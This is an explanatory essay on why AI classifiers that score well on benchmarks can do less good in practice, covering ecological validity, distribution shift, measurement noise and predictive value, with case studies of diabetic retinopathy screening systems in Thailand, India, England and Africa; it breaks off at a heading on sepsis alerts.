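# Why classifiers that pass benchmarks can fail in use: the ecological validity of AI evaluation

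## What a benchmark score measures and what a deployment needs

A classifier is a system that assigns an input to one of several categories. For example, it might label a photograph of the back of an eye "refer" or "do not refer", or a security camera's picture "weapon" or "no weapon". Most classifiers today are built with machine learning. Developers fit a statistical model to many examples that people have labelled, then check how well the model labels examples that were not among them. They usually do this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled examples with a scoring rule. Hospitals, schools and carmakers install classifiers partly because of their benchmark scores, but some of these systems have done much less good than the scores suggested.

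The cases a classifier receives in use may differ from those in the benchmark, or may be recorded with worse instruments. Even a correct output has no effect until a person or machine acts on it. Researchers discuss much of this as ecological validity, which today means roughly how well performance in a test predicts performance in actual use. The term has a disputed history, and the dispute bears on how to test a classifier.

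### What benchmarks are good for

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a combination of a dataset and a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset represents a task, and the metric summarizes successes and failures on individual examples as a single number.

Benchmarking began in the 1960s, when standard test programs helped buyers choose between rival computers. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, promoted a similar arrangement for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained their systems on public data, and a referee scored every entry in the same way. Researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Face recognition adopted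 this approach in 1993. Before then most developers had tested on their own pictures, so nobody could make an informed comparison between their algorithms.

A benchmark can compare two classifiers fairly using examples unlike those in a working hospital, but to predict how either will perform there, it needs examples like the hospital's own. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a benchmark serves as a proxy because nobody can test a system on every possible input, and that it must capture enough of the structure of the deployment setting to be a valid one. The paper also requires that the model has not trained on the benchmark's examples and that it has learned the concept the benchmark's designers had in mind.

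### Brunswik's term and how it changed

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a property of an object in the world. Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, gives the example of height in the visual field, which has some ecological validity as a cue to size because larger objects tend to reach higher in it. One could likewise compare the ecological validity of forehead height and vocabulary as cues to a person's intelligence.

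Brunswik made the idea part of his lens model. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain the model with an observer who guesses strangers' ages from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with true age. Its correlation with the observer's guesses shows how much the observer relies on it. The observer's "achievement" is how well the guesses match the true ages.

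An image classifier fits this scheme. Patterns of pixels are the cues, the disease is the property in the world, and a benchmark score measures achievement. The scheme also shows how a good score can mislead. Brunswik complained that in the rat experiments of his day the food was always behind the black door rather than the white one, so door colour predicted food perfectly. In most natural surroundings, cues are only partly reliable. A rat that relies on door colour does very well in such a maze, but we can't infer from its success how it would forage elsewhere. The same is true of a classifier that relies on a feature that happens to be a near-perfect cue in the benchmark.

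Brunswik's remedy was "representative design", in which researchers sample situations from a defined environment as carefully as they sample people from a defined population. Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998) describes the "double standard" this was meant to end. Psychologists would recruit hundreds of subjects, have them all judge the traits of a single person, and then publish conclusions about how people judge people. A benchmark with 100,000 images from one hospital has the same flaw, because it samples many patients but only one hospital.

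From about 1974, psychologists began to use Brunswik's term differently. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) recount in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that Ulric Neisser wrote in 1976 that ecological validity is a reminder that artificial experiments may differ from the everyday world in ways that matter. The term had described cues, but it came to describe experiments, settings, tasks and results. Hammond objected that the new usage merged two concepts Brunswik had kept apart, the validity of cues and the representativeness of experiments, and so deprived psychology of a precise tool. He also objected that it made vagueness respectable, because researchers could claim that an experiment reflects "the real world", which he called "an absurd concept", without specifying the conditions to which the result is supposed to apply.

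Hammond lost the argument over the word. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) defines ecological validity as the degree to which benchmark tasks resemble real workflows and cites Brunswik's 1956 book in support, which is the conflation Hammond complained of. The older sense survives in research on judgement, where *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, uses the term for the correlation between clinical information and the patient's actual state. Hammond's second objection is the one that matters for AI. Calling something "ecologically valid" is empty praise unless someone specifies the clinic, the camera, the patients and the staff.

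*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) was an early paper to apply the term "ecological validity" to AI benchmarks. It covers software that people instruct in ordinary language. It recommends starting with a particular group of users who need help with a particular task, and ending by having those same users try the finished system.

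Their clearest example of a benchmark that departs from this comes from research on answering questions about pictures, which was partly meant to help blind people. The best-known dataset, however, paired good photographs from an existing collection with questions from sighted crowd workers, who were told to stump a "smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, gathered photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Many had no answer because the photograph was too poor or showed the wrong thing. Models of the kind built for the first dataset struggled on VizWiz, although the task had the same name in both.

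De Vries and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring of conversations. Automatic scoring usually grades each reply as if every earlier turn had gone correctly, so it cannot measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes, as it must in use.

### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, lack it when people treat them as measures of general vision or general language understanding, because their designers assembled tasks largely from what was available. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a clearer case from Asadi and colleagues (2026). Models reached top scores on benchmarks of questions about chest X-rays without receiving the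 X-rays, so the scores did not measure the ability to read them. The models probably inferred the answers from the wording of the questions.

External validity is broader than ecological validity. It concerns whether a finding holds for other people, places and tasks, and de Vries and colleagues treat ecological validity as the special case in which the other setting occurs naturally. A test can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on another. An X-ray benchmark might measure the reading of X-rays, and its results might hold for a second research collection, but it might still poorly predict performance in an emergency department that takes most of its images with a portable machine. Recent reviews of language-model benchmarks therefore record these kinds of validity separately. For instance, the coding sheet of *Measuring what Matters* (2025) has a separate entry for whether a person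 would really use a model in the way tested.

Someone deciding whether to install a classifier in a particular clinic needs a test that predicts how well it will work there. An artificial test that does this is more useful than a realistic one that doesn't. Realism is a means to accurate prediction, so the useful question is which differences between the test and actual use make the prediction less accurate.

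### Distribution shift

Statisticians describe a stream of cases by its joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability that an input x occurs together with a true label y. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) in use differs from p(x, y) in the data on which developers built or tested the classifier. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

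The vertical bar means "given". Either factor in a pair can change while the other stays the same, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define the standard types of data shift.

Covariate shift occurs when only the input distribution p(x) changes, as when developers train a model on younger patients and a clinic uses it on older ones. The correct label for any given input stays the same, but the model's average accuracy can still change. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of daytime pictures and 70% of night pictures, both on the benchmark and in use. It scores 95.2% on a benchmark with nine daytime pictures for every night one, but only 84% at a site where half the pictures are taken at night.

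A change in p(y) alone is called prevalence shift, or label shift. Prevalence is the share of incoming cases that have the condition. Sick people look just as they did in the benchmark, but there are more or fewer of them. This strongly affects how likely a flagged case is to have the condition, as the arithmetic below shows.

In concept shift, the relation p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. Covid-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A model fitted to those records would have learned labels that did not match the next month's records.

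Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of different types of dataset shift more common than not in healthcare. For example, when a model moves from a hospital to general practice, the prevalence of an illness falls because a family doctor's patients have not yet been through a referral. The illness also looks different because those patients tend to be at an earlier stage of it.

The types describe a change without explaining it, so they are a worse guide to the remedy than the cause is. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model works at the hospital that developed it but fails at another. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and try a standard correction, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors,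 which give different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to calibrate the equipment. Researchers also classify such cases differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between scanners under covariate shift, whereas Butler and colleagues use different imaging equipment as their example of a change in p(x | y), the way a given disease shows up in the data.

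A shift can also be hard to detect. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that inputs in use arrive without true labels, which makes it difficult or impossible for a hospital to recompute accuracy on its own patients.

### Noise in the instrument

The example of the monitors suggests separating the world from the record of it. Let z be the scene: the actual retina, the actual road. Let x be the measurement that an instrument makes of it, and e the error that the instrument adds:

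x = f(z, e)

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses the simpler form x = f(z) and treats a change of device as a change in f. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift. Their example is a model trained on images from a high-resolution research scanner and then used on images from the weaker scanners in ordinary clinics.

A classifier receives x but not z. If a diseased eye and a healthy eye produce the same blurred photograph, the classifier must give both the same label, and one of the two labels will be wrong. No classifier can do better than choosing the more probable label for each x, so the highest possible accuracy is the average, over all measurements, of the larger of p(disease | x) and p(no disease | x). If 100 photographs are too blurred to carry any information about disease, and 30 of them come from diseased eyes, the most accurate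 policy is to label all 100 healthy. That policy labels 70 correctly and misses all 30 diseased eyes.

Partial noise works in the same way. Suppose that healthy eyes score 0 on some scale and diseased eyes score 1, that the two are equally common, and that the instrument adds normally distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.25, the best possible classifier is right 97.7% of the time. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.5, that figure drops to 84.1%. More training data or a larger model cannot raise this limit, because the missing information is not in x. A cleaner lens or a second photograph can raise it. No rule that works from x can beat the best rule that works from z, because someone who observed z directly could always add the noise and apply the same rule.

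Benchmark designers often discard poor-quality inputs because experts cannot label them reliably. This makes the highest achievable accuracy greater on the benchmark than in use, where the classifier will also receive poor inputs. Some medical classifiers return "ungradable" when an input is too poor to label, which avoids a wrong answer but leaves the patient without one. Clinics in Thailand had this problem when they began to screen eyes with such a system.

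### What a flag is worth when cases are rare

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true. Benchmarks more often report two other quantities. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The nurse's quantity is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it depends on prevalence as well:

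positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all people who are true cases with a flag. The denominator adds the false alarms.

A hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In a test on 10,000 people, half of whom have the disease, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 sick people and 250 of the 5,000 healthy ones, so 94.7% of its flags are correct. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disease, the same classifier flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 15.4% of its flags are correct. Its overall accuracy still rises from 92.5% to about 95%, because it is slightly more accurate on healthy people, who now make up 99% of the group. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate in this second group.

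To make half of the flags true at 1% prevalence, with sensitivity still at 90%, specificity would have to reach about 99.1%. Operators can raise specificity by raising the threshold, the score above which the classifier raises a flag, but a higher threshold also misses more true cases. Prevalence also changes what a score means. If an output of 80% was an accurate probability in the balanced test, the same input has a probability of about 4% at 1% prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns computer-aided detection of early cancer in the gullet, describes prevalence shift as a distinct problem that ordinary development workflows do not handle well enough. Developers have to deal with it when they recalibrate the scores, choose the rule that turns scores into decisions, and assess performance.

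The arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, which is true if only prevalence changes. If the sick people there are also less visibly sick, as in the move from hospital to general practice, the benchmark overstates sensitivity as well.

### From the input to the intended effect

A true flag is still only a flag. People install classifiers for an intended effect, such as fewer people going blind, and several things must go right before the effect occurs. One can write the share of true cases that end up helped as a product, in which each share counts only the cases that got through the stage before:

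share helped = (case seen) × (input usable) × (case flagged) × (flag acted on in time) × (action works)

A benchmark normally measures the third factor. The fourth depends on a mediator, the person or device between the classifier's output and its effect, such as a nurse, a dispatcher or a brake.

In an invented example, a screening programme sees 1,000 true cases, and 80% of them have usable inputs. The classifier flags 95% of the cases with usable inputs. Staff act in time on half of the flagged cases, and the action helps in 80% of those. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 cases in this programme and under two possible improvements.

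| Stage | As it stands | Sensitivity raised to 99% | Share acted on raised to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases seen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Input usable | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Flagged | 760 | 792 | 760 |
| Acted on in time | 380 | 396 | 456 |
| Helped | 304 | 317 | 365 |

A classifier with 95% sensitivity on usable inputs looks excellent, but the programme helps only 304 people, fewer than a third of those it was set up for. Raising sensitivity to 99%, a fine benchmark result, would help about 13 more, while getting staff to act on 60% of flags would help about 61 more. Even a classifier that missed nothing would bring the total only to 320. If a clinic reached only 70% of the true cases, the total would fall from 304 to about 213, but the classifier's score on any image collection would not change.

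The classifier still matters. If its sensitivity were 40%, it would be the weakest factor and the obvious one to improve. Better software can also be copied cheaply to a thousand clinics, whereas extra nurses are expensive. The calculation shows only that improving a factor already near 100% adds little. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) looked at 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering and concluded that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the human outcomes people wanted. Twenty-eight cases cannot establish how common the gap is, but they suggest that the other factors are often well short of 100%.

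The product is a way of keeping accounts, but its factors depend on one another and can't be adjusted separately. An operator who lowers the threshold to reach 99% sensitivity also gets more false alarms, and staff who receive more false alarms may respond to fewer flags. In the example, a fall in the share acted on from 50% to 48% cancels the whole gain from higher sensitivity. Accepting worse photographs as usable raises the second factor and will probably lower the third. The cases that pass each stage may also differ from those that drop out. If the classifier finds mostly advanced disease, treatment may work less well for the people it flags than for patients in general.

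The 304 also include people whom a doctor would have found and treated without the classifier. The classifier's contribution is the difference between 304 and the number who would have been helped without it. Measuring that difference requires a comparison group.

The product covers only true cases, so it leaves out harm from false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 true cases come from a population of 100,000, a prevalence of 1%, and specificity is 95%. If 80% of the healthy people's inputs are also usable, the classifier flags 3,960 healthy people alongside the 760 true cases. At ten minutes of staff time each, those false alarms take 660 hours. They can also cause needless treatment and fright.

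## Eye screening for diabetic retinopathy in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. It begins with a non-proliferative stage and can progress to a proliferative one, which carries a high risk of permanent sight loss (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*). At any stage, the macula, the central part of the retina, may also swell, which is called diabetic macular oedema.

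Patients with diabetic retinopathy usually notice nothing until the disease is advanced, so health services screen people who feel well. Early detection matters because half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and laser treatment and drug injections make blindness much less likely, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025).

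The usual screening test is a fundus photograph, a colour picture of the retina that a nurse or technician takes through the pupil. A small pupil or a cataract can spoil it. Drops that widen the pupil help, but they blur the patient's vision for a few hours, so many clinics first try without them. A trained grader then gives the eye one of five grades: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Most of the programmes below refer a patient to an eye doctor if either eye has macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy. Doctors call this "referable" disease. A classifier that replaces the grader therefore returns "refer" or "do not refer", or it may return "ungradable".

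Thailand has a strong reason to want such a classifier. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the country has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists. Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The national screening programme began in 2013 and aimed to screen 60% of diabetic patients a year, but it had never reached 50%, partly because it lacked trained graders.

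### Results on stored photographs

Google developed its classifier on more than 130,000 photographs from EyePACS, an American collection, and from Indian hospitals. The first results, published in 2016, came from a retrospective test on photographs that clinics had already taken. On 9,963 American images, the classifier had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% for referable disease at the stricter of two thresholds, and 97.5% and 93.4% at the looser one. Results on 1,748 French images were similar.

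The 2019 study tested the classifier on photographs of 7,517 patients from Thailand's national screening programme. The classifier had a sensitivity of 96.8% for moderate or worse retinopathy, against 73.4% for the programme's own graders, who were ophthalmologists in some regions and nurses or technicians in others. Its specificity was 95.6%, slightly below the graders' 98.0%. This was a serious test by the standards of the field, because the patients came from the country where Google meant to use the system, the photographs came from several makes of camera, and the classifier was compared with the people who did the job.

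Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues left 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15%, out of the accuracy figures because the regional grader, the classifier or both had marked them as ungradable. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the classifier's performance.

The reference standard was also lenient. A panel of specialists mainly examined images on which the grader and the classifier disagreed, so a diseased eye that both had passed as healthy usually counted as a correct answer for both. To estimate the effect, the researchers sent the panel a random 5% of the agreed images, and the panel upheld 96.2% of the shared labels. Healthy eyes are so much more common than diseased ones that even a small error rate among them hides many missed cases. Extrapolating this result to the whole set lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 96.8% to 86.2% and the graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%. The classifier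 was still more sensitive than the graders, but it missed about one case in seven instead of one in thirty.

### Fieldwork in eleven Thai clinics

Google then put the system into clinics. Over eight months, a team led by Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at the company, regularly visited eleven clinics in two provinces to observe and interview nurses (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*).

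Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a distant ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased but not how badly, and they hoped to learn to grade better from the system. Some doctors dismissed the nurses' readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and several nurses hoped the system's results would support them.

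The system could return a result in under ten minutes, but it often returned none. Its developers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality, because a blur or a dark patch might hide signs of disease. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. The 2019 study had left such photographs out of its accuracy figures.

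Under the original protocol, patients whose photographs the system rejected as ungradable had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a picture in which they could see no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing it. The software also ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload each photograph over their internet connection. At one clinic where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., a nurse said that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

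Some of what the researchers saw was encouraging. Nurses could identify a diseased eye on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede told the magazine that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients didn't much mind whether a person or a machine read their pictures.

As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team prevented needless journeys by changing the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's medical record before anyone had to travel. The classifier did not change. The review took a specialist a few minutes, and a rejection no longer automatically meant that the patient lost a day.

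Beede's team worked alongside a prospective accuracy study, which followed patients as they arrived. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) reported the study's results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The system gave its recommendations in real time, and regional retina specialists then read every image as a safety measure. For vision-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the specialists. Their specificities were almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%.

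So the classifier read photographs in working clinics at least as well as specialists did, and a failure to recognise the disease can't explain the poor experiences in the fieldwork. The programme also referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the study's accuracy results in their commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, but called the wider advantages, such as better attendance after referral and savings in staff time, "implied but unproven".

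### An audit in India

The largest check on the same system in routine use comes from southern India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used the system to screen more than 600,000 patients. Brant and colleagues, who include staff of Google and Aravind, audited 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, one per patient, drawn at random in batches between January 2019 and July 2023. Of the patients, 38% were from rural areas. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image, and Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three reached a consensus.

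For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. Prevalence was 3.7% among gradable images. Of 10,000 gradable images, 370 would therefore show severe or proliferative disease, and the system would flag 359 of them. It would also flag 347 (3.6%) of the other 9,630. About 51% of its flags would be correct (the positive predictive value), close to the 50.7% that the audit reports.

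A flag that is right about half the time is still useful in this setting, because flagged patients are about 14 times as likely as the average patient to have advanced disease, and the next step is an eye examination, which does little harm. The misses were also less serious than the sensitivity suggests. The system under-graded four severe or proliferative cases, but it labelled all four moderate, which also leads to a referral. Every patient in the audit whose photograph showed severe or proliferative disease was therefore referred. For a programme meant to prevent blindness, this result matters more than the 97.0%.

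The system did less well at giving an answer. It labelled 20.9% of the images ungradable, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. At least 351 patients therefore had a photograph that a doctor could read but the system rejected. The system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that don't open fully.

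The sensitivity and specificity leave out the fifth of patients to whom the system gave no grade, as well as the images on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, which are probably the difficult ones. Some clear cases of severe disease also seem to have dropped out. The ophthalmologists found 146 eyes with severe or proliferative disease. Four misses out of 146 would give a sensitivity of 97.3%, but the stated 97.0% fits a total of about 134. If that inference is right, the system rejected about a dozen photographs in which doctors could see severe disease. Those patients were still referred, but as "ungradable", which gives a clinic no reason to see them quickly.

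The reference standard also has limits, because the ophthalmologists saw only the photographs. Each photograph covers 45 degrees of the retina, so both the doctors and the system can underrate disease that lies mostly outside the frame. The audit defines macular oedema by visible deposits near the macula, which is a weaker test than the retinal scan that hospitals use.

Rejected images also account for more than half of those that would trigger a referral. The system found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674 images and rejected 947 because of their quality. Together, these 1,621 images are 36% of the sample, before counting any patients with macular oedema alone. Some patients with rejected images may have avoided a referral, because staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if none was gradable.

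### Three products in Punjab

Google's system is one of many on the market, and a study in northern India found that products differed widely in accuracy. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) invited five companies to have their products tested on 250 patients, mostly at a rural health centre, using a low-cost camera without pupil-dilating drops. One company declined. Another, whose product had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, left after interim results showed low specificity. The other three products had sensitivities for any retinopathy ranging from about 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. One product flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, although the reference grader found disease in only 133.

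The team chose the product with the best balance of sensitivity (68.4%) and specificity (96.0%). The company spent four months adding severity grades, detection of macular oedema and referral advice. The team then installed the product at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab, where an optometrist photographed 686 eyes of 343 patients between February and June 2022.

Duggal and colleagues report that sensitivity for retinopathy had risen to 99.6% at this site and specificity had fallen to 64.7%. They suggest that the extra training raised sensitivity and that cataracts lowered specificity. But they also report that the system found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders in 189. A system with 99.6% sensitivity would have flagged about 188 of those 189 eyes, so it could not have flagged only 124 in all.

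The figures are consistent if the analysis treated "no disease" as the positive class. The graders could read 636 eyes, and the study reports that 28.9% of these had disease. That is 184 eyes, but the study states a count of 189, which would be 29.7%. The table below is reconstructed from these numbers and does not appear in the study.

| | System: retinopathy | System: no retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
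| Graders: retinopathy | 119 | 65 | 184 |
| Graders: no retinopathy | 2 | 450 | 452 |
| Total | 121 | 515 | 636 |

The system correctly cleared 450 of the 452 healthy eyes (99.6%) and correctly flagged 119 of the 184 diseased eyes (64.7%). The first figure is the specificity and the second is the sensitivity, but the published results swap the two names. The two published predictive values also match these counts. The system cleared 515 eyes, of which 450 were healthy (87.4%), and flagged 121, of which 119 were diseased (98.3%).

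If this inference is correct, the deployed product missed about 35% of eyes with retinopathy and raised almost no false alarms. That is close to its performance in the first comparison, so there is no dramatic improvement to explain. A health official who read only the published sensitivity would believe the product missed 0.4% of eyes with retinopathy.

The product did better on referable disease, where the study's labels appear to be the right way round. It found 79% of those cases with a specificity of 98.1%. It detected macular oedema in only about a quarter of the 34 eyes that had it.

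### How strictly to reject poor images

The Punjab product's quality check did nearly the opposite of Google's. The graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the product accepted 46 of them. According to the reconstruction above, it then labelled 43 of those 46 free of retinopathy. Of the 50 ungradable eyes, 21 had cataracts, which are themselves a reason to see an eye doctor.

Developers can adjust the threshold of the image-quality check, just as they can adjust the disease classifier's. A stricter check raises the classifier's measured accuracy on the remaining images but leaves more patients without a grade. With a lenient check, nearly everyone gets a grade, but some of those grades are unreliable. A benchmark that contains only gradable images cannot distinguish the two, because neither check would reject many of them. Brant and colleagues say that Google's threshold prioritized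 the accuracy of the disease grades and that each institution could in principle choose its own threshold.

The right setting depends on what happens to a patient whose image is rejected. England's national programme employs people to grade photographs, so an image the software cannot read can go to one of them. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues assumed this arrangement in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), which compared eight commercial products on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. They invited 25 vendors, including Google, which did not take part. The products never had access to the human grades. If a product could not read an image, the study counted the image as flagged, because a person would then look at it.

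The eight products' sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and they flagged between 13.5% and 69.5% of visits by people without referable disease. The most sensitive product, from NEC, would have left people to grade 73% of all visits, so it would have saved little work. Another product, MONA, would have left them only 23%, but it missed about 16% of referable cases. Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with signs of disease at the macula, and all eight products found more than 95% of proliferative cases. Ansari and colleagues describe a similar spread among seven products tested on retinal photographs of American military veterans, with sensitivities from 51% to 86%.

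The English data also show the drawback of leniency about photograph quality. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted visits that human graders had marked ungradable among the cases a product should flag, every product's detection rate fell. MONA's fell from 84.2% to 75.2% overall, and from 76.2% to 59.1% among people aged 75 or over. MONA must have cleared many patients whose photographs a trained person could not read. The overall rate for EyeArt, another of the eight products, fell only from 98.2% to 97.8%.

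Where no grader is available, a patient whose photograph is rejected may have to travel a long way, and a patient wrongly cleared may lose sight in an eye. Better photographs reduce both risks, and darkening a room to get them is cheap compared with retraining a classifier. In Punjab, poorly controlled lighting and problems with the power supply initially made 26% of images ungradable. The team sealed the windows of a room, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen, and improved the seating and equipment. The share of gradable images rose to about 96%. The optometrist's photographs also improved with practice over the four and a half months.

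### Attendance after referral

A referral prevents blindness only if the patient goes. In the Punjab deployment, the programme referred 64 people. A month later, Duggal and colleagues tried to telephone them all, reached 28, and found that nine had sought a review. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. The paper counts all nine as having visited an ophthalmologist, but its breakdown shows that five went to places without eye care. Of the other four, one had received laser treatment, and a doctor had advised another to have injections.

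Nine of the 64 people (14%) are known to have attended, but the true figure may be higher because some of the 36 people whom nobody reached may also have gone. A related study of older patients, *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), found almost the same rate, with 23 of 159 referred people attending. Some of its patients came from the same health centre in the same months, so the two studies are not fully independent. The pandemic had also closed some facilities. In interviews, people said they knew little about the disease, could not afford the visit or had no easy way to travel. Attendance did not clearly differ by age, income, education or health insurance.

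An instant result might lead more patients to attend a referral, because a nurse can explain it while the patient is still in the room. Mathenge and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Rwanda, which Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) review in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. A classifier screened everyone, and 275 people with referable disease entered the trial. Half heard the result immediately, and the other half heard three to five days later, after a person had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second.

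The same classifier had selected both groups, so the trial isolates the effect of speed from that of accuracy. The difference of 12 percentage points is large enough to matter, but the trial was small and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). A human grader who replied within minutes might achieve the same result, but software can reply that quickly in every clinic at once if the internet connection works and the system accepts the photograph.

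A rough calculation suggests that better attendance would help more than a better classifier. In Punjab, the product found 79% of eyes with referable disease, and 14% of referred people are known to have sought a review. If these rates apply to people with referable disease, about 11 in every 100 are referred and seek a review. A perfect classifier would raise that to 14, while the existing classifier would reach 41 if attendance matched that of the Rwandan group given immediate results.

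Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and found, with low certainty, that patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend an eye examination after AI-assisted screening as under usual arrangements. In some of the studies, the AI group also got reminders or help with booking. In two of them, the comparison group was diabetic patients whom a clinic had sent for an eye examination without screening them first, and people have more reason to go once a test has found something.

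One of the six studies tested Google's system in Thailand again, alternating weekly between the AI and grading by nurses. Attendance was 89.1% in the AI weeks, when patients also got automatic text reminders. For the nurse-graded weeks, the review gives 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another, and the difference from the AI weeks is not statistically significant with the second figure. In the same study, 58.3% of images were ungradable, far more than in the Indian audit. The clinic used no pupil-dilating drops for the first three months and then introduced them.

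A trial in Tanzania should give a firmer answer on whether faster results get more patients to the eye clinic. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), gives a target of 2,364 participants in a region where only 42% of referred patients had been attending. The trial compares an immediate result and face-to-face counselling with a result sent by text message or given by telephone some weeks later. The main outcome is the share of people with true referable disease who reach the eye clinic within eight weeks, so cases that the classifier misses count against it. The entry, last edited in April 2024, lists no results.

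Yuan and Lee warn that specialist care may not be available even where screening and attendance improve. If the Thai programme met its target of screening 60% of 4.5 million patients, and referred 31.5% of them as the prospective study did, it would produce about 850,000 referrals in a year. That is more than 560 for each of the country's 1,500 ophthalmologists, and many of these patients would be referred because the system could not grade their photographs.

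## Sepsis alerts in United States hospitals

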